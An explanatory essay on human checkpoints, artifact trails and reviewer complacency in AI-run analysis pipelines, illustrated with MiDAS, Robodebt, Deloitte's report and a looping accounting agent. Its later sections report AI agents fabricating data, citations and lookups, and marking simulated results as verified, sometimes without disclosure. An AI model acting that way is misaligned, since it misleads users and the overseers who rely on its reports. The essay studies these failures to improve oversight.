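# Human checkpoints, records and reviewer complacency in multi-step AI analysis pipelines

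## What is an unattended analytical pipeline, and what does supervising one involve?

An unattended analytical pipeline is a sequence of data-analysis steps that runs from raw data to finished report with nobody watching. Each step uses the output of earlier ones, so an early mistake can affect the final report. Ordinary scripts have done such work overnight for decades. In newer pipelines, an AI agent writes and runs the scripts. An agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a code interpreter or a database query, and acts on what they return. The difference matters most when something unexpected happens. If a column in the source data has been renamed, an ordinary script usually crashes and leaves an error message for somebody to find. An agent is more likely to work around the missing column and continue, which may be sensible or may change what the analysis measures.

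Supervising a pipeline like this means deciding when a person reviews the work, what they review, and whether they can stop the pipeline.

Take a drug-safety team responsible for one medicine. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send reports of suspected side effects to a national database, and every Monday an agent runs the same eight steps:

1. Fetch the new reports and add them to the old ones.
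2. Clean them, repairing dates, units and misspelled drug names.
3. Remove duplicates, since a patient, a hospital and a manufacturer may each report the same case.
4. Classify the free-text descriptions, so that "yellow eyes" and "raised liver enzymes" both count as possible liver injury.
5. Choose a comparison group of other drugs.
6. Fit a model to estimate whether a reaction turns up more often in reports about this medicine than in reports about the others.
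7. Check the result, for instance by repeating the fit with different settings.
8. Write the report.

Every step leaves files behind: a dataset, a script, a table, a chart, a log, a draft. Each of these files is an artifact.

In its simplest form, step 6 divides one share by another. Suppose the database holds 1,000 reports about the medicine and 30 of them, or 3%, mention liver injury. Of 20,000 reports about the comparison drugs, 200 do, or 1%. The ratio is 3, and the team investigates anything above 2. The ratio counts reports and not patients, so a high value is a reason to look further but doesn't prove that the medicine caused the injuries. Now suppose that in step 5 the agent picks comparison drugs that can harm the liver, and 2% of their reports mention liver injury. The ratio drops to 1.5, and Monday's report contains no warning. This is a silent defect, an error that triggers no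 failed test or warning. The output looks right because nothing crashed and the division is correct.

Doctors then go on prescribing a medicine that may be injuring patients' livers, and the mistake can last for months if the agent reuses the same comparison group next Monday. A false alarm also does harm, because people may stop taking a drug they need. This could happen if those 30 reports came from only 10 patients and step 3 failed to remove the 20 extra copies. The true figures would then be 10 reports out of 980, and the ratio would be about 1.

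### Approving actions, deciding at checkpoints, or reading the report

The team could have a person approve every action the agent takes. The usual tool is the permission prompt, a request to approve a single action, such as one command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally worked this way. Its default settings required approval for every file write and shell command, so a user couldn't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained in March 2026. If the Monday run takes 200 actions and each approval takes 20 seconds, the approvals take a little over an hour. The bigger problem is that they are spread across the whole run, so somebody has to stay at the screen, and the work stops whenever that person leaves.

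In return, approval prompts give the team decent protection against accidents such as a command that deletes a folder or uploads patient records to a public site, but much less against the bad comparison group. The approver sees that choice as a line of code that filters a table by a list of drug codes, among 200 other lines that are equally safe to run. To see the problem, the approver would have to work out what the line is for, and a prompt about one command gives little help with that.

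At the opposite extreme, a person reads only the finished report. This might take twenty minutes, and the agent can run all night. A careful reader will notice an absurd number, a missing chart or a conclusion that contradicts its own table, but could mistake an incorrect ratio of 1.5 for the result of a quiet week. Even when the reader does suspect something, the pipeline has already finished, so a fault in step 3 means redoing everything from that step onward.

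Supervised autonomy lies between these. The pipeline works alone between defined checkpoints, and at each one it stops until a named person approves, asks for changes or halts it. The drug-safety team might have three checkpoints, each taking fifteen minutes to review. At one of them, the reviewer would see the list of proposed comparison drugs and the reason for choosing them before any model had used the list. A pharmacologist could spot the liver problem there in a minute. However, a pipeline that reaches a checkpoint at 2 a.m. sits idle until somebody arrives at nine. The reviewer can also miss anything that happened between checkpoints and left no visible trace in the material under review. For example, if step 4 files half the jaundice cases under "eye disorders", a reviewer who sees only the totals is unlikely to notice.

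Permission prompts and checkpoints are different kinds of things. People often treat them as differing only in size, which I think is the easiest mistake to make in this area.

At a permission prompt, a person decides whether one command may run, mostly on security grounds, while at a checkpoint they decide whether a stage of the work is sound enough to build on. Users respond to the two differently. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since most commands are harmless and a plan gives a reader more to object to. Still, users who reject that many plans are evidently reading them.

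Permission prompts are also ceasing to be the default. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used an automated classifier in place of the user's clicks. It checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. For the Monday analysis, the classifier is a fair replacement for the clicking, but the choice of comparison group still goes unchecked, because choosing the wrong drugs destroys nothing and sends nothing outside the user's environment. Few steps in an analysis are irreversible until somebody acts on the report. Even across agents of all kinds, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions as irreversible.

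The same study gives some idea of how people supervise agents when they have a choice. Newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) So many experienced users had switched from approving actions to watching the agent work. A programmer with the session open can supervise this way, but nobody is watching a pipeline that runs while the team is asleep, so the stops have to be part of its design.

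How much a reviewer can check at a checkpoint depends on the material they can open. The artifact trail is the complete saved set of artifacts and decisions, from which a person can trace a result back to its inputs. With this trail, a reader who doubts the 1.5 can open the list of comparison drugs, the script that used it, and the note of who approved it and when, instead of relying on the agent's own account of what it did. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), by Du, Yin and colleagues, draws on agents at work at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It recommends logging every tool call with its arguments and result in a searchable form, and having an operator confirm any action that changes an instrument or can't be undone. It also warns against accepting an agent's statement that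 it has finished a task, or its memory of an earlier approval, in place of the actual record.

### Supervisory control

People supervised automated systems long before language models existed. In refineries, waterworks and power stations, automatic controllers keep each temperature, pressure and flow near its target, while an operator in a control room watches the whole plant and steps in when necessary. Engineers call this supervisory control. The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan gave the standard definition in *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992): people program a computer intermittently and receive information from it continually, while the computer runs the control loop.

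Supervisory control comes in two forms. In one, the process runs continuously and a person checks it from time to time and adjusts it. In the other, the machine accepts an instruction, carries it out alone, reports the result and waits for the next instruction. A pipeline with checkpoints takes the second form. Because the machine makes the fast corrections itself, a slow human reply delays the work but doesn't destabilise it. Engineers valued this property for robots controlled over slow communications links, and it holds equally well when a reviewer takes hours to reply.

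The analogy doesn't extend to the gauges. A plant operator can compare a tank's temperature with the temperature it should have, but the drug-safety team has no instrument that displays the true ratio, which is why it needs the analysis. A reviewer therefore has to judge the reasoning and the intermediate files, which takes longer than reading a gauge and requires knowledge of the subject.

### How long agents now work alone

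None of this was urgent while agents could work for only a few minutes before losing track of the task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks their progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, a 2025 model, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its list that December, Anthropic cites a METR estimate of nearly five hours. If the Monday analysis would take a skilled analyst half a day, it was already within that time horizon. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models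 were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

METR explains that a horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent runs, and that agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. Success "half the time" is an average across tasks. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A team whose analysis falls in the failing third would get a bad report every Monday. METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and computer security, and a program can score the results. METR has found that agents do substantially worse under more holistic scoring. A drug-safety analysis has no automatic score, so METR's figures probably overstate how well agents would do on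 one.

Most actual runs are much shorter. In Anthropic's February study, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The growth was in the longest 0.1% of turns, which went from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which measured whole sessions, found a median of one minute, with the longest 0.1% lasting at least 94 minutes.

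Newer figures suggest longer stretches. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reported that Claude Code was working nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Vorwerck writes for Anthropic, which sells the product, and the previous default interrupted constantly, so part of that gain comes from removing the prompts. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m.; it ran until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes to review in the morning. *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which the company's coding agent built a design tool from scratch, running for about 25 hours without interruption and producing some 30,000 lines of code.

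Unlike the Monday analysis, Zhou's overnight jobs improve a measurable score, so the agent can check after each attempt whether the last change helped. Even Zhou goes back to reviewing the agent's work by hand when it will reach other teams.

People still step in often on long tasks. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to company data reported in eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. By November, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.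 Results varied widely by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

Ordinary users are also giving agents bigger jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that, by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. Approving every command in a job of that size is impractical, and reading only the final report is risky given these success rates. The remaining option is to review the work at checkpoints, but two things can weaken them over the months.

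Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system by the person meant to monitor it, usually after the system has worked well. For example, after a weekly pipeline has run forty times without a problem, the reviewer may approve the comparison group without opening the list of its members.

The other is drift, a change in a pipeline's behaviour over time that nobody chose. The model's supplier may release a new version, or the database's managers may recode a field, and the same instructions then produce a different analysis.

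## What has happened when such pipelines ran without close review?

In the four cases below, review was either missing from the start or failed to catch the errors. Two of them, Michigan's search for unemployment fraud and Australia's Robodebt scheme, used fixed rules and data matching, not language models. These two are the best documented because public bodies later re-examined them and published their findings. The other two involve language models, and much less about them is public.

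### Michigan's fraud findings, 2013 to 2015

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system, MiDAS, to look for fraud in October 2013. The system searched the agency's database and flagged cases where a claimant's information didn't match the employer's. Steve Gray, a lawyer for claimants, told Michigan Public (2015) that a fraud finding then followed "very quickly and without any human intervention". Michigan charged a penalty of 400% of the disputed amount, the highest rate in the country according to a document on file with the Maryland General Assembly, so a claimant accused of taking $2,000 faced an $8,000 penalty. The state could collect it from the claimant's wages and tax refunds.

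In nearly two-thirds of the cases that the state later reviewed, the program had decided alone. An investigator had some part in the rest.

Mismatches can have innocent causes, and the agency created many of them itself. Employers reported wages quarterly but people claimed benefits weekly, so the agency averaged each quarter's wages over its weeks. If someone earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost the job, the average would be $600 a week for all 13 weeks. That person would appear to have hidden seven weeks of work, despite truthfully reporting none. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

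The state's final count is in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It covers findings that nobody had appealed:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

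Many accounts of MiDAS give an error rate of 93%. That number comes from an earlier review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that covered only some of the cases. An "error" here means a fraud finding that was later reversed. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to, but without meaning to cheat.

The 44% figure is more useful for anyone designing a checkpoint, because an investigator had been involved in all 22,589 of those cases and a second review still overturned nearly half of the findings.

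Interim figures from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency suggest why. By May 2017 the agency had rechecked 14,454 findings that involved staff and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had rested on averaged wages. An investigator who trusted the wage figure in such a file would have agreed with the computer. Finding the mistake took a week-by-week breakdown from the employer, and the agency conceded that employers often didn't comply. Another 15% of the reversals came after staff reached the claimant and learned something new. So many of these errors couldn't be found by reading the file, however carefully.

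The 85% and 44% error rates cover only the findings that the agency issued and leave out any flags that investigators threw out, so the gap between them doesn't mean that investigators caught about half of the errors. Suppose investigators received 100 flags and 85 were wrong, as with the computer-only findings. If they upheld all 15 sound flags, and 44% of everything they upheld was wrong, then they upheld about 12 wrong flags and threw out the other 73. They would then have caught 86% of the errors, but nearly half of the findings they upheld would still be wrong, because so few of the flags were sound to begin with. The agency didn't say how many flags its investigators threw out, and the cases it sent them may have differed from the computer-only cases. But at any checkpoint where most of the incoming work is wrong, even a good reviewer will approve a lot of bad work.

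Gray, who was outside the agency, noticed a jump in fraud cases around the time the new system arrived. Computer-only decisions still continued until 7 August 2015, 22 months after they began, according to Government Technology. The first published error rate came in December 2016, and Representative Sander Levin then called for a review of every automated case. The agency finished that review in August 2017. By then its total had grown from roughly 50,000 cases in May to 62,784, plus 4,955 that claimants had already appealed. The agency did not explain the increase, which makes its records harder to trust.

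The cases involved 49,910 people, and the agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million. The refund total understates the harm because it leaves out many claimants who had never paid the penalty but had spent up to four years with a fraud finding against them.

### Robodebt, 2015 to 2019

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same averaging mistake on a larger scale. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010, so it compared the annual pay figures that employers had given the tax office with the income recipients had declared each fortnight. Where the two didn't match, it asked the recipient to explain online. If the recipient didn't supply evidence that the department accepted, software spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights, recalculated the benefit and charged the difference as a debt.

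Suppose somebody earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly declaring no income. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned (a simplification), the software calculates that this person was overpaid by A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights out of work. It sends a bill for A$6,500, although the person owes nothing. The arithmetic is correct, but the method gives the right answer only for people with steady incomes, which people who move on and off welfare rarely have.

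The department had used the same tax data for years, but with human review. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, described the earlier process in an overview that the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduced. A mismatch was only a reason to open a file. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. They read the file, contacted the recipient, and asked the employer for detailed pay records if the discrepancy remained. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that it matched their actual earnings.

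Robodebt deliberately removed nearly all of this to eliminate the expense of compliance officers, and its predicted savings depended on the change. The aim was to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement", according to the inquiry, as quoted by Self-Employed Australia, an association for the self-employed. A compliance officer asking an employer for payslips would have found the error in the example above on the first attempt.

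The Robodebt scheme ran for about a year and a half before the problem was noticed, and for almost three more years before it was stopped. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator, reports that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government persisted with it until November 2019. The delay had little to do with detection, since thousands of recipients knew that their debts were wrong and many said so, but nobody with the power to halt the scheme did. A reviewer at a checkpoint needs that power.

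The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, Mortgage Business reported. The inquiry concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", a line Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day the inquiry reported. More than six years after the averaging stopped, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published its investigation of six people whom the inquiry had referred to it.

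### How far the two schemes resemble an agent

MiDAS and Robodebt were in one respect easier to repair than an agent's work would be. A fixed rule makes the same mistake on every file, so once officials accepted that averaging was wrong, they knew which kind of case to reopen. An agent may pick bad comparison drugs one week and misread dates the next, and finding the first mistake doesn't help reviewers find the second. However, an agent can detect that somebody's wages stopped in June and look for the reason, which an averaging rule cannot do.

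Both schemes resemble AI pipelines in how the work was arranged. In each, the mistake came early, when a quarterly or annual figure was converted to a weekly or fortnightly one, and every later calculation was correct. Someone who saw only the final debt was no more able to spot the mistake than the drug-safety reader is to notice that a ratio of 1.5 should have been 3. (The next section covers how errors move from step to step.) Both schemes also produced findings faster than people could recheck them. Michigan's staff began reopening cases in 2016 and took until August 2017 to review 22 months of output. An agent that works all night can create a similar backlog.

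Robodebt's software also went ahead with the averaged figure when a recipient didn't answer. A modern pipeline could easily repeat this flaw by accident if a checkpoint times out and lets the run continue when nobody replies. The log may well record the lack of a reply as an approval.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government, 2025

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a report on the computer system that automatically penalises job seekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. The department had bought the report from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. As is usual for a consulting project, Deloitte examined the system, compared it with the law and the department's requirements, wrote up the findings and added references. It later disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o language model for part of the work.

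If anyone at Deloitte or the department checked the report's references before publication, they didn't check thoroughly. Several were to academic works that don't exist. The report also quoted a Federal Court judgment about Robodebt, but the quoted passage isn't in the judgment.

Christopher Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors within weeks. The report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book that Rudge had never heard of and that seemed to be outside her field. In early October, about three months after the original appeared, the department posted a corrected version with 127 references instead of 141. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The firm confirmed that some references were wrong but didn't say publicly that the model had invented them, although language models are well known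 to do this.

The department said that the report's recommendations stood, and perhaps they did. But any review the report had received had missed errors in the references, which were the easiest part to check. Looking up a book takes a minute and no special knowledge, while checking an analysis of a government computer system could take an expert days and would require access to the system. Rudge could expose the errors from outside because the references were in print, but an outside reader would probably never discover any mistake the model made in the analysis.

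### The accounting agent that looped, 2026

In the fourth case, which was small and fast, an unnamed global financial-services company gave an agent the job of reconciling anomalies in its accounting ledger, with permission to read and change its internal billing databases directly. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), by Google's security firm Mandiant. Most of that report is about attackers, but this case involved none. Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, brought it to wider notice. The details below come from Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a second-hand summary by someone whose company runs its own fleet of agents and argues for the kind of limits it uses.

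The agent came to a record with a corrupted empty field, and the tool it called to format the record failed. Nothing in the set-up required the agent to stop and ask a person, so it kept trying to correct the record, making more calls to a paid service with each attempt. It made over 15,000 calls in under an hour, costing about $50,000 in total, and disrupted live business transactions. Churchill doesn't estimate the cost of the disruption, which may have been higher than the cost of the calls.

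Those totals average more than four calls a second, at about $3.33 a call. Alerting a human is of limited use at that speed, because an employee who took fifteen minutes to respond would have been too late to save another $12,500. Alerts based on spending are slower still. On Amazon's cloud service, a call appears in the activity log within minutes, but its cost reaches the billing data a day later, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). Churchill recommends a hard limit that the software checks before every paid call, and a rule that an agent must stop and escalate when it meets an error it can't resolve. A limit of 200 calls would have kept the bill to about $670.

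This was the only one of the four failures discovered within the hour, because it was so expensive. If the agent had filled the empty field with a plausible amount and moved on, the run would have cost a few dollars, no transaction would have stalled, and the ledger would contain a wrong number that looked like all the others. A spending cap would not catch that error. A person or a separate check would have to compare the agent's correction with the original invoice.

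### Why the cases give no failure rate

All four cases came to light because somebody found the error and made it public. Pipelines that worked well without review don't attract an inquiry, and neither do pipelines whose errors nobody has found yet. Without knowing how many of each there are, we can't estimate the chance that a given pipeline will fail, however many failures we collect. Michigan's 85% doesn't give that chance either, because it is the share of fraud findings that the state reversed. It leaves out the claims that the program correctly let pass and any fraud it missed.

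The detection times are biased too, and probably make discovery look quicker than it is, because the failures that take longest to discover haven't been found yet. Robodebt ran for about four and a half years. An agent-run pipeline that went wrong just as quietly in mid-2025 and lasted as long would run until about the end of 2029.

Whether an error is discovered also depends on who it harms. People falsely accused of fraud receive a letter demanding money, know it's wrong and have good reason to contest it. In both Michigan and Australia, their complaints did much to expose the problem. Patients taking the medicine whose ratio came out at 1.5 get no such warning. If a patient's liver fails, the doctor may add a report to the database, but the pipeline will still use the wrong comparison group when it recalculates the ratio on Monday.

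## How do errors enter a pipeline and reach the final report?

Suppose each of the eight steps in the Monday analysis is right 98% of the time, and errors in different steps are independent. The chance that all eight are right is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. In general, if n independent steps each succeed with probability p, a run is free of errors with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, that probability is about 66%, so about one Monday report in three contains a mistake. For 95% of reports to be free of errors, each step would have to be right about 99.4% of the time.

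Multiplying the accuracies of each stage can overstate the problem. Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, describe a ten-stage pipeline for reviewing medical studies, in which people make five of the decisions. They calculated that 95% accuracy per stage would give 60% over ten stages, but gave three reasons why the true figure should be better. People correct some errors at the decision points. The statistical stages run ordinary code, so the language model can't introduce errors there. And many errors stay local. If the model wrongly leaves out one study, the later stages still handle the others correctly. In the drug-safety example, losing one of the 30 liver reports moves the ratio from 3.0 to 2.9, and the team would still investigate. Lin and Yeh had no accuracy data for their pipeline, so they couldn't say how much better the true figure would be.

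The formula can also be too optimistic. A team usually measures p by testing each step on correct input, but after a mistake the next step receives wrong input and may do much worse. Errors are correlated too, which matters most when one step is supposed to check another. If a step goes wrong in 5% of runs and a separate check catches 80% of errors, 1% of runs get through with an error. If the same model does both jobs and misunderstands the data the same way each time, the check may catch almost nothing, leaving the figure near 5%.

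Errors can be correlated because a model reads its own earlier output, including its mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls the result self-conditioning, meaning that earlier errors make later ones more likely. The paper also reports a similar pattern in roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failed runs reviewed on three agent benchmarks, though deciding which steps were wrong took some subjective judgement. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". According to the survey, the evidence points instead to runs that either go fine or go badly off course, and nobody can yet reliably predict which.

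### Is it the number of steps or the amount of text?

As an agent works, its context grows. The context is everything the model reads before its next action, including instructions, earlier results and its own notes. A long run might therefore fail because it has many steps or because the model has too much to read. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tried to separate these two causes with 10,664 runs of nine models on four artificial tasks whose answers a program could check exactly. In three tasks, the model followed a list of operations, such as updating account balances or editing a short string of letters. In the fourth, an agent used a tool to follow a hidden chain in which each link revealed only the next.

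For the three list tasks, Mittal presented the same problems in three ways. The model received one operation per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all the operations in a single message. Each doubling of the number of operations halved the odds of success with the shortened history and cut them by about a third with the full history. The single message gave a similar decline to the full history, from a lower starting point. The steeper decline with the shortened history is evidence against too much text being the problem, since less text should then have helped. Mittal concluded that the number of dependent steps causes the decline, and warned against trimming an agent's history to save money.

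The warning seems sound, but the conclusion about the cause is weaker. Shortening the history also removed the model's working notes, so the experiment may have measured the effect of losing them. The lists had at most 32 operations, far less text than an overnight run produces, and Mittal didn't run this comparison on the tool-using task. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are old by late 2026, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents.

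The shape of the decline is more useful. The formula pⁿ fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but the tool-using task shows where it breaks down. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded on chains of two and four links, then fell to 67% at eight and 27% at sixteen. A constant success rate per step that gave 67% at eight links would give 82% at four and 45% at sixteen. The real decline started later and was then faster, so a successful trial on a short version of a pipeline is poor evidence about the full one. (Mittal also projects 42% success over eight steps from an average reliability of 61% per step. By the formula it should be 2%, so the paper's projections are best ignored.)

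### One wrong duplicate rule, step by step

An error can reach the final report even if every later step is done correctly. In the earlier false alarm, for example, the 30 liver reports came from 10 patients, each reported three times.

1. Fetch: a hospital, a manufacturer and a foreign regulator each report the same patient, and the database gives every report its own case number. The download is complete.
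2. Clean: the agent repairs the dates and spellings. One of the three reports leaves out the patient's age, so the records still don't look identical.
3. Remove duplicates: the agent keeps the latest version of each case number. This deletes 150 outdated versions but leaves the 20 extra liver reports. The log says "150 duplicates removed".
4. Classify: the agent marks all 30 reports as possible liver injury, and is right every time.
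5. Choose a comparison group: the agent picks suitable drugs this time. Of their 20,000 reports, 200 mention liver injury.
6. Fit: 3% divided by 1% gives a ratio of 3. The 95% confidence interval, which expresses the statistical uncertainty, runs from about 2.1 to 4.4, entirely above the team's threshold of 2.
7. Check: the agent repeats the fit with different settings and gets about 3 each time, because every version uses the same 30 reports.
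8. Report: the draft gives a ratio of 3, says that it held up under every check, and mentions that the agent removed duplicates.

Only step 3 went wrong. Steps 6 and 7 then made the result look more certain than it was, because the interval was calculated as if the 30 reports were 30 patients. With the correct count of 10 patients, the ratio would be about 1.0 and the interval about 0.5 to 1.9, entirely below the threshold.

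The rule in step 3 is normal. *Disproportionality analysis of adverse event reporting with aspirin, statins, and their co-exposure* used essentially the same rule on two decades of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), following the agency's recommended procedure. The rule works for follow-up reports filed under the original case number, but it can't detect when reports under different case numbers describe the same patient.

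Missed duplicates appear to have distorted a published result. In 2022 Tian and colleagues analysed FDA reports on a family of cancer drugs, removing duplicates by identification number. For one drug, niraparib, they found 16 reports of a rare lung disease and an odds ratio, which is similar to the ratio used here, of 471.20. *Adverse event profiles of PARP inhibitors* (Schilder, Golembesky and colleagues, 2023) investigated this result. Automated matching cut the reports to six, and the case files for those six listed the same country, treatment dates and manufacturing lot number. One report came from niraparib's manufacturer and five from other companies, which had reported the case because the patient had also taken their drugs. Schilder and colleagues concluded that there was probably only one patient. They work for GSK, which sells niraparib, and they obtained files for only six reports,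 but the matching lot numbers are hard to explain any other way.

It is hard to write a better rule for finding duplicates. In *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025), FDA reviewers read 2,297 reports by hand and classed 901 as duplicates, in 237 sets. Only 16% of the sets had reports that agreed on all seven fields compared, including age, sex, country and suspected drugs, so a rule that required a full match would miss most duplicates. Comparing the written descriptions catches more, but among reports from the same safety review, a cutoff that caught 92% of duplicate pairs also flagged 30% of pairs that weren't duplicates. Merging those pairs would remove real patients from the data. Duplicates left in the data can also hide a danger by inflating the number of liver injuries in the comparison group.

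Other silent errors come from similarly ordinary choices. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes three that produce no error message: a database query that groups by the wrong column, one that omits a required filter, and a clinical analysis that selects patients by visit date instead of diagnosis date. When *RITE* (2026) tested online-shopping agents on tool results that contained silent errors, wrong categories did more damage than wrong numbers, and errors early in the workflow did the most damage. A faulty duplicate rule is more like a wrong category than a wrong number, because the rule determines what counts as one case and every later number depends on it.

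The information needed to find an error may be gone by the final step. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false financial claims through a chain made up of a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer, all of them AI agents. By the third stage, a wrong figure for Boeing's costs had become a confident sentence about supply-chain disruption. The reviewer had no source documents and approved the sentence as sound reasoning. Without any checking, 60.7% of the false claims reached the end of the chain, and a check at the end reduced that only to 58.4%.

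### Where failed runs first went wrong

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs back to the first error that led to the failure. The runs came from two public collections and six multi-agent systems, and most involved research questions that required searching the web or using files. For each run, a separate copy of Claude, Anthropic's model, read the full record and filled in a form with 38 fields covering where the error began, what carried it forward, whether anything contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

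The median first error came 18% of the way through a run. Of these first errors, 42% were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as a lookup that an agent reported but never performed. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those (88%) no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

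In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the wrong belief, plan or data that later steps relied on. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

These figures don't measure how often agents recover from mistakes, because the sample includes only failed runs. A run in which an agent found and corrected the error would probably have succeeded and been left out. Wang and colleagues do mention some errors that agents repaired before a different error made the run fail. The figures do show that missing information wasn't the main problem in most of these failures.

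The model may also have misread some of the 95 long logs, and Wang and colleagues have no figures on how often human readers would agree with it. For 88 of the runs, they compared the first error the model identified with earlier human labels of the decisive mistake. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of these runs, and where they differed, the model's step was usually earlier. That fits the difference in definitions, since the first error can come before the decisive one.

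A common remedy for a failed computation is to go back to a saved state and run it again. According to the annotations, going back to just before the first error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun anything, so the 35 is the model's estimate. In 56 runs, the cause was in the plan, the task instructions or the stopping rule, so the agents would have repeated the error. In the other four, the error had already spread to data shared with other agents. If a dropped connection cuts Monday's download short, restoring the previous state and fetching again solves the problem, but if the plan says to match duplicates by case number, rerunning step 3 leaves the same 20 extra reports.

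Errors can also come from outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter cut off the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A text search found these cases, so they don't depend on Claude's judgement. Human labellers blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25.

### Making up missing data

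An agent may also invent its input. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models tasks that they couldn't honestly complete. In one, a file of machine-sensor readings contained column headings but no data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named four machines that weren't in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

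Yang and colleagues then studied the three missing-data tasks more closely, running each model three times on each task, for a total of 63 runs. They told the agent not to stop, ask questions or give up because of missing data. They then did another 63 runs without those instructions.

| Outcome | Stopping forbidden | Prohibition removed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent made up data | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |
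| Agent made up data and didn't disclose it | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

Giving the agents permission to stop made them much more honest about inventing data, but they still invented it almost as often. They probably kept inventing data because training rewards models for finishing tasks. Yang and colleagues also argue this, but their experiment didn't test it.

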